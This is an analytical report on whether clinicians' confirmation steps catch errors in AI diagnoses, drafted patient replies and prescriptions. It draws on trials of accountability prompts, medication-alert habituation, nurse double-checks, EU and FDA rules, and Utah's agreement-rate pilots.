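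The prompt on disagreement seems to have helped a lot. It also made physicians agree with ChatGPT more and revise their diagnoses more often than the control group did. The software had invited them to reconsider before anything was final, so perhaps they did not feel committed to their first answers.

Liu and Wu don't report separate results for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell whether the prompt made physicians check more carefully or only defer more. The gain of 12.5 points is about one and a quarter more correct diagnoses out of ten. If ChatGPT was usually right when it disagreed with them, physicians could have achieved this gain by accepting its answer slightly more often, without studying the cases any further.

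However, greater deference can't easily explain the whole pattern. Physicians in the equal-responsibility group also agreed with ChatGPT more and revised their answers more, yet they had the lowest accuracy. Some of this may be chance, since each group had only 24 physicians. Still, agreement rose by similar amounts in the most and least accurate groups, which illustrates why the acceptance rate is a poor guide to accuracy.

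It is also unclear which part of the prompt mattered. Liu and Wu describe a prompt specific to each group, so the prompts may have differed in wording as well as timing. Liu and Wu also did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

The paper reports much better calibration with the prompt: the average gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group. The researchers presumably averaged confidence and accuracy across cases before comparing them. The figures can't come from a case-by-case comparison, because a gap of 0.04 would then mean that physicians were almost certain of every correct diagnosis and had almost no confidence in any wrong one. A physician can do well on the averaged measure while being equally confident about right and wrong answers.

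Liu and Wu added the trial to a clinical trial registry only retrospectively, and the journal warns readers to consider this when judging the results. I would not give this much weight, because they had filed their plans on another platform before collecting data. The group sizes are odder, with exactly 24 physicians left in every group. Liu and Wu say they used simple randomisation, which does not balance the groups, and excluded nine of the 105 physicians for failing attention checks. Chance alone would produce such an even split about once in 1,000 trials. There may be a harmless explanation, such as the platform recruiting until each group was full, but the paper doesn't give one.

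Even if the benefit is real, the prompt gives no protection when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because it appears only when they disagree. The second-look prompt in the Danish eye-screening prototype has the same limitation.

### When the AI's result stays in the record

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether a permanent record affects how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

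In the first session, the radiologists had no AI. In the others, they saw results they believed came from an AI, though a researcher had chosen the results. Eight of these results were false alarms and four were false all-clears. In one session, the radiologists heard that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete the results. In the final session, the results would again stay on file, and the software drew a box around each suspicious area. The table shows the radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

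| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an unnecessary CT (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Failed to recommend a needed CT (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |

Radiologists recommended fewer unnecessary scans when they thought the hospital would delete the AI's results. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded, and that they assume agreeing is legally safer.

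This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had suspected the experiment's purpose and had not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting. That left five radiologists judging eight false alarms each, or 40 decisions per session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a statistical model and seems too low for such a small change. If two decisions changed in one direction and none in the other, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.5.

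All six radiologists are among the paper's nine authors, although the researchers did not tell them the experiment's real purpose until it was over. The radiologists knew this was research and faced no risk of a lawsuit, so a real record might affect radiologists more than the experiment suggests.

Wrong AI results affected the radiologists' recommendations far more than whether the hospital kept a record of those results. They raised unnecessary recommendations by about 29 points even when the radiologists expected the hospital to delete the results. In every session, the radiologists believed that two researchers would compare their performance with their colleagues', so expecting to be evaluated did not prevent the errors.

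Many confirmation steps create this kind of permanent record. A one-click design can store the AI's finding, the radiologist's verdict and the time of the decision. Deleting these records might make it easier for radiologists to disagree with the AI, but the hospital would lose the data it needs to measure how often the AI is wrong. The hospital could instead keep them in a separate quality-control database, though local law would determine whether a court could demand them.

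### How jurors judge a missed finding

Radiologists have some reason to worry about recorded disagreements. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment, also led by Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality and decided whether each was liable.

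In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

Each version had about 260 readers at most, so the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. The rise to nearly 75% is too large for that. The participants only read a short description, while real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so the percentages could be quite different in court.

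The jurors read only about a case in which the AI was correct. In that case they were arguably right, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after software has pointed it out has ignored a useful warning, which seems worse than missing it alone. But they did not see how many of the AI's other warnings were false, or how many of those the radiologist had rightly rejected. A patient has no reason to sue over a false alarm that a radiologist correctly dismissed.

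This gives radiologists a one-sided incentive. In the earlier example, where missing a disease does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, a test is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 5%. But if a radiologist expects dismissing a correct warning to be 99 times as bad for their career as ordering an unnecessary test, they will order tests whenever the chance is above 1%.

If a radiologist accepts 100 AI warnings that each have a 2% chance of being right, they will, on average, find two cases of disease and order 98 unnecessary tests. If each unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm and each case found prevents 19, the tests do 98 units of harm and prevent 38. The radiologist has protected themselves but harmed patients overall, and anyone reviewing the record would find no disagreements with the AI to ask about.

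Deference does not always hurt patients. The Swedish screening trial and the chest X-ray experiment both suggest that radiologists may sometimes give AI too little weight. If they are dismissing many correct warnings, fear of a lawsuit could lead them to accept more of them. But it would be a crude way to improve their judgement, because it would also make warnings based on weak evidence harder to dismiss.

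Telling jurors the AI's error rates seems to help the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to one third once they knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. A hospital could store these rates with each AI result, so that anyone later reviewing a disagreement would know how often the AI is wrong. The rates should come from the hospital's own patients where possible.

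### Why a written justification worked for antibiotics

The best evidence that requiring clinicians to explain their decisions can change those decisions comes from a trial without diagnostic AI. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports on 248 clinicians in 47 practices. The trial aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as ordinary colds.

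In some practices, the software prompted clinicians to type a reason when they tried to prescribe an antibiotic for such an infection. It put the reason in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If they left the box empty, it recorded there that they had given none. They could avoid the note by cancelling the prescription.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in these practices, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. Everyone had received training on the guidelines, which may explain part of the fall in the control group. The researchers estimated that the justification itself reduced prescribing by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Another version of the software, which suggested alternatives to antibiotics without prompting clinicians for a reason, had no statistically significant effect.

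The trial is weaker support for a text box beside an AI suggestion than it looks, because it did not meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions particularly well. Clinicians had to explain a decision they had already provisionally made, and they knew what their colleagues would think of it, because the guidelines advised against antibiotics for these infections. The theory predicts that people in this position will conform to their audience's views. The researchers wanted clinicians to conform, since the guidelines were right in nearly every case.

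The accountable students in the flight simulator had a similar advantage, because they could satisfy the researchers by reading the gauges. In both settings, people could improve their decisions by following a clear standard, even if accountability did not make them better at weighing evidence.

Diagnosis often has no such standard. When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a faint shadow, no guideline can settle which of them is right. A radiologist who wants to satisfy the hospital has to guess which answer it would prefer, and the most obvious guess is the AI's. The hospital may unintentionally encourage this, for example by praising the software's accuracy or asking why a department overrides it so often.

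The antibiotic trial also asked for a reason only when clinicians did something that was usually wrong, so the easiest choice was usually the best one. A hospital can't do this with an AI suggestion unless it knows whether the suggestion is right. Asking for a reason only to override makes it easier to accept errors, and asking for one only to accept makes it easier to reject good advice. Asking every time favours neither choice, but it takes longer and will probably produce a lot of copied text.

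Some AI suggestions conflict with a clear standard. The AI might report a suspicious mass where the patient has a known surgical implant, or suggest a disease that a reliable laboratory test has ruled out. In these cases, a hospital could reasonably ask clinicians who accept the suggestion to explain why, in a note that their colleagues will read. The software would need access to the rest of the patient's record to recognise the conflict. For most ambiguous scans, the hospital would do better to have a colleague ask how the radiologist reached the diagnosis, without hinting at the answer.

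## Does a confirmation step keep working in routine care?

Most experiments on confirmation steps lasted an hour or two per clinician, but a clinician in routine care might confirm thousands of AI suggestions a year. Nobody seems to have followed a diagnostic confirmation step for as long as a year. Hospitals have used similar steps for years, including medication alerts and double-checks by nurses, and in many cases staff kept completing the step but stopped doing most of the checking it was meant to ensure. Steps that appear only when something is likely to be wrong may stay effective for longer, though they miss any error that doesn't trigger them. European and American rules require that clinicians be able to check an AI's output, and Utah measures how often physicians agree with it, but none of these rules requires evidence that the check catches errors.

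### Habit and rarity

Habituation means responding less to something the more often it appears. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians, after enough false alarms, override alerts automatically and then overlook the occasional one that could have prevented harm. An accept button gives clinicians many chances to form the same habit. Someone who checks 10,000 suggestions a year from an AI that is right 98% of the time will find nothing wrong with 9,800 of them, however carefully they look.

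A separate problem is that people miss rare things even while looking for them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary work of a screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same mammograms in a test where half the cases showed cancer.

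Some loss of vigilance is reasonable. Suppose a radiologist notices a feature on a scan that is ten times as likely to appear when the AI's suggestion is wrong as when it is right. In an experiment where half the suggestions are wrong, the odds are 10 to 1 that this one is wrong, and the radiologist should reject it. If only 2% of suggestions are wrong, the odds are 10 to 49. The suggestion is still about 83% likely to be right, so rejecting it would usually be a mistake.

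A clinician who catches most of the AI's errors in an experiment may accept more of them at work, even if they check just as carefully. The hospital's records will look much the same whether the clinician is still checking or has stopped.

A hospital can reduce habituation by prompting clinicians less often. To deal with the rarity of errors, it has to make them more common among the cases clinicians are asked to check, either by choosing cases that are more likely to contain errors or by mixing in test cases with planted errors.

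### Medication alerts

Hospital software has long warned doctors when they order drugs that interact dangerously. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of these alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital. Physicians overrode 6,551 of the 7,098 alerts (92%). *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient.

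A high override rate doesn't prove that physicians ignore the advice. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons they gave for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did what they said, they followed the alert in about 60% of the cases that the hospital counted as overrides. But these reasons look like standard phrases from a menu, and a busy physician may pick one just to dismiss the alert.

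Clinicians are also right to override many alerts. At one large academic hospital in the review, the software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and later analysis found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. This cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the remaining ones more readily.

Physicians sometimes accept most alerts even without such a redesign. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, analysed 46,212 alerts and found that physicians' acceptance ranged from 71% for outpatients to 78% in the emergency room. The most frequent alerts concerned excessive single doses and major drug interactions, which may be easier to take seriously.

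If clinicians mainly learn to dismiss screens as quickly as possible, the high override rates for medication alerts are a reason to expect high acceptance of AI diagnoses, including wrong ones. The quickest way to dismiss an alert is to override it, so a physician who has stopped reading alerts will reject the software's advice. When pressing an accept button is the quickest way to continue, the same habit would lead the physician to accept the AI's diagnosis.

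Some hospitals have tried alerts that physicians can't simply click past. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a randomised trial of one with 1,981 clinicians. The alert blocked orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order for at least ten minutes in 57% of cases with the block and 14% without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

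The equivalent in diagnosis would be software that stops a radiologist acting alone from dismissing an AI finding. The trial suggests that this would change what radiologists do, but it ran for only about six months and doesn't show whether the effect would last. Such a block would also do harm whenever the AI was wrong and the radiologist had good reason to disagree. The interaction between the two drugs was well established, whereas an AI finding based on a faint shadow is less certain.

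### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. This check is more like confirming an AI's diagnosis than responding to an alert is, because the second nurse approves work that somebody else has already done.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order without knowing the first nurse's answer, as in a commit-first workflow. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the answer, like a radiologist who sees the AI's finding and clicks "accept".

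*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, and the primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. An audit of signatures alone would have shown high compliance but not whether the checks were independent.

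*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, helps explain how this happens. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and primed checking was a way to get both signatures. The wards were short of staff and time, and the nurses knew the medicines and the patients. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The researchers call the process "performative at best".

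That nurse's reasoning is hard to argue with because it is usually correct. A radiologist who has agreed with the AI's last 200 findings can reason the same way about the next one.

Even in simulations, staff often leave out most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which tested how safely hospital staff gave opioids, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most commonly checked item.

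There is little direct evidence that hospitals should require independent checks, perhaps because such checks are so uncommon. The argument for them is that if two nurses each overlook 5% of errors, independently of each other, only 0.25% will get past both. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent.

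Diagnosis is probably a harder case. The second nurse can check the dose against the original order, but a radiologist has no equivalent document. The AI also tends to make errors on images that radiologists find difficult, so the two will share more mistakes than independent checkers would. Checking a dose can become a formality even with a written order, so clicking to confirm a reading of an ambiguous scan surely can too.

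### AI-drafted messages

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician edits and sends each reply, and sending it is the confirmation step. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this step in a simulation, which *PCMED Project's Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained planted errors.

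Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without editing them, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

If these ranges are for each of the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. An edit shows that a physician read at least part of a draft, but a hospital can't count it as a caught error.

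The sample was small, so if 14 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. But the physicians missed most of the errors under conditions that should have made them easier to catch. The test covered only 18 messages, and more than one draft in five was wrong, far more than physicians would expect at work.

Sending a drafted reply is much like signing a drafted radiology report, because every error stays in unless the physician removes it. Unlike when reading a scan, the physician can often check a statement against the patient's record or general medical knowledge, which might make errors easier to catch.

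Clinicians seem warier in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details gave physicians more editing to do. But the drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so many edits may have shortened the text without correcting it.

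Missed errors could matter even if few drafts are dangerous. In a study reported by Mass General Brigham, 7% of AI-drafted replies would have been unsafe if left unedited. If physicians missed 70% of those, about one reply in 20 would be sent with unsafe content. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two quite different studies.

### Prompting less often

Prompting clinicians only in selected cases should slow habituation, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed an alert about painkillers such as ibuprofen, shown only for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Acceptance did not decline over the five years, with clinicians accepting 60% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024 and 62% to 66% in each of the years between.

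The clinicians also seem to have considered the individual patient when responding to alerts. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken one of these drugs before, while the totals imply that they accepted 912 of 949 (96%) for the other patients. They also accepted more alerts for patients with the more severe form of the genetic trait (70%) than for those with the milder form (61%). Someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would not produce this pattern. The figures don't show what happened to the previous users, so we can't tell whether the clinicians were right to override so many alerts for those patients.

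But the alert was rare. Even in 2024, clinicians received only 612 in total, fewer than two a day, so few individuals can have seen it often enough to get used to it. If a selective prompt appeared 20 times in every shift, clinicians might well start ignoring it, as they do other alerts.

*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Of the units that double-checked only high-alert drugs, meaning those most likely to cause serious harm, 69% reported at least five medication errors a year, compared with 27% of units that double-checked every drug and 38% of units that double-checked none. This is weak evidence against selective checks, because checking some drugs is unlikely to cause more errors than checking none. More plausibly, units introduced selective checks after they had problems, or the units that check selectively are better at noticing and reporting errors.

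The trigger for a selective confirmation step determines which errors it misses. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 suggestions, of which 200 are wrong, and 1,000 of the suggestions are low-confidence, including 120 of the wrong ones. A prompt on only the low-confidence cases would appear one tenth as often as a universal prompt, and the AI would be wrong in 12% of the prompted cases instead of 2%. But the 80 errors made with higher confidence would get no prompt.

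If clinicians who have grown used to a universal prompt catch a quarter of the 200 errors, they catch 50. To do as well with the selective prompt, they would have to catch 42% of the 120 low-confidence errors, assuming they catch none of the rest. That seems achievable if the prompt keeps their attention and the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It may not be a good guide on a new scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients, where an AI can be confident and wrong.

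A prompt that appears only when the clinician and the AI disagree misses every error they share, and shared errors were half of the AI's errors in the earlier example of 1,000 scans. It also requires clinicians to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

Prompting clinicians only in high-stakes cases makes sense because mistakes there do the most harm, but it doesn't select the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong. If the AI's error rate is 2% in both high-stakes and other cases, clinicians will still find nothing wrong at 49 of every 50 prompts. They would probably habituate more slowly than with a universal step, because they would see fewer prompts.

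With any of these triggers, clinicians may be reassured when no prompt appears, as some seem to have been when predictions were withheld in the respiratory failure experiment. A hospital could add prompts to a small random sample of the remaining cases. The lack of a prompt would then be slightly less reassuring, and following up the sampled cases would show how many errors the trigger misses.

### What European and American rules require

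Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, a term that appears in the article.

These requirements do not yet apply to diagnostic AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Copies of a system already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and in those cases it can limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. The law firm Taylor Wessing nevertheless advises makers of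 AI medical devices to prepare to comply with both the AI Act and device law.

Article 14 concerns what a design allows people to do and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could run a trial with planted errors to show that its design permits effective oversight, but the article doesn't require one. Technical standards might eventually fill this gap. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on companies' quality management, and the rest were still in development.

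Training may not fill this gap either, because the 2026 regulation also softened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. One is that the developer must intend clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

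The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software, how they validated it and its known limitations, according to CITI Program, a training provider. The agency also considers that software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, because clinicians wouldn't have time for it. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the FDA hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

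All of this is useful because it lets clinicians check a recommendation, but it doesn't ensure that they will. The AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial could compare ChatGPT's recommendations with conventional references, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. A developer can meet the FDA's condition without measuring how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject.

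Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, so most AI in radiology remains a regulated device. Companies may support an application for such a device with studies in which clinicians read scans with and without it. Those studies can show that the AI improves overall accuracy without showing whether clinicians catch its errors.

### Utah's agreement rates

Utah is testing an approach that goes further, with temporary agreements that let companies use AI to issue certain prescriptions, at first under close review by physicians. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, and Legion's renews a narrower range of psychiatric drugs. Nolla's AI, which Utah approved in October 2026, comes closest to diagnosis because it assesses mild acne from photographs and patients' answers, and can issue a first prescription for a cream or gel.

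| Company | A physician approves before issue | A physician reviews afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | A sample each week |

The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Utah has since tightened Doctronic's first stage by requiring 250 filled prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage.

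Only the first stage contains a confirmation step. After that, the patient may already be using the drug when a physician looks at the case.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before it moves to lighter review. For Legion, the office requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

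High agreement can mean that the AI is accurate or that the physicians aren't checking. Suppose the AI is wrong on 3% of requests, and physicians never reject a correct decision. If they catch every error, agreement is 97%, and the AI fails at the first stage. If they catch only 30% of the errors, about the share physicians caught in the messaging experiment, agreement is 99.1%, and the AI passes both stages. If they approve everything without looking, agreement is 100%.

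Nolla's report that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations is hard to interpret for the same reason. This rate is lower than the one Utah requires of Legion, but Nolla's clinicians may have been more careful, or acne may leave more room for disagreement.

Utah also looks beyond the agreement rate. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk in cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate". But these ratings leave out wrong renewals that a physician approved, because in those cases the physician and the AI agreed.

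Complaints and reports of harm might reveal some of those errors, but probably not quickly, because patients on outdated treatment may have no reason to complain. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, partly out of concern that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

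Utah is now drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft dated 24 November 2026 that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and lists five things that don't count. The draft would give the state grounds to object to a physician who approves prescriptions in bulk. But it would still be hard to tell from a log whether a physician who opened a case and clicked "approve" had evaluated anything.

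Utah could test whether physicians' reviews catch errors during the first stage of a pilot, when physicians are already reviewing every request. They could decide a sample of requests before seeing the AI's answer, and the state could mix in old requests with known errors, without any real prescription depending on them. If the physicians caught most of those errors, their agreement with the AI on the remaining requests would be much better evidence that it was safe.
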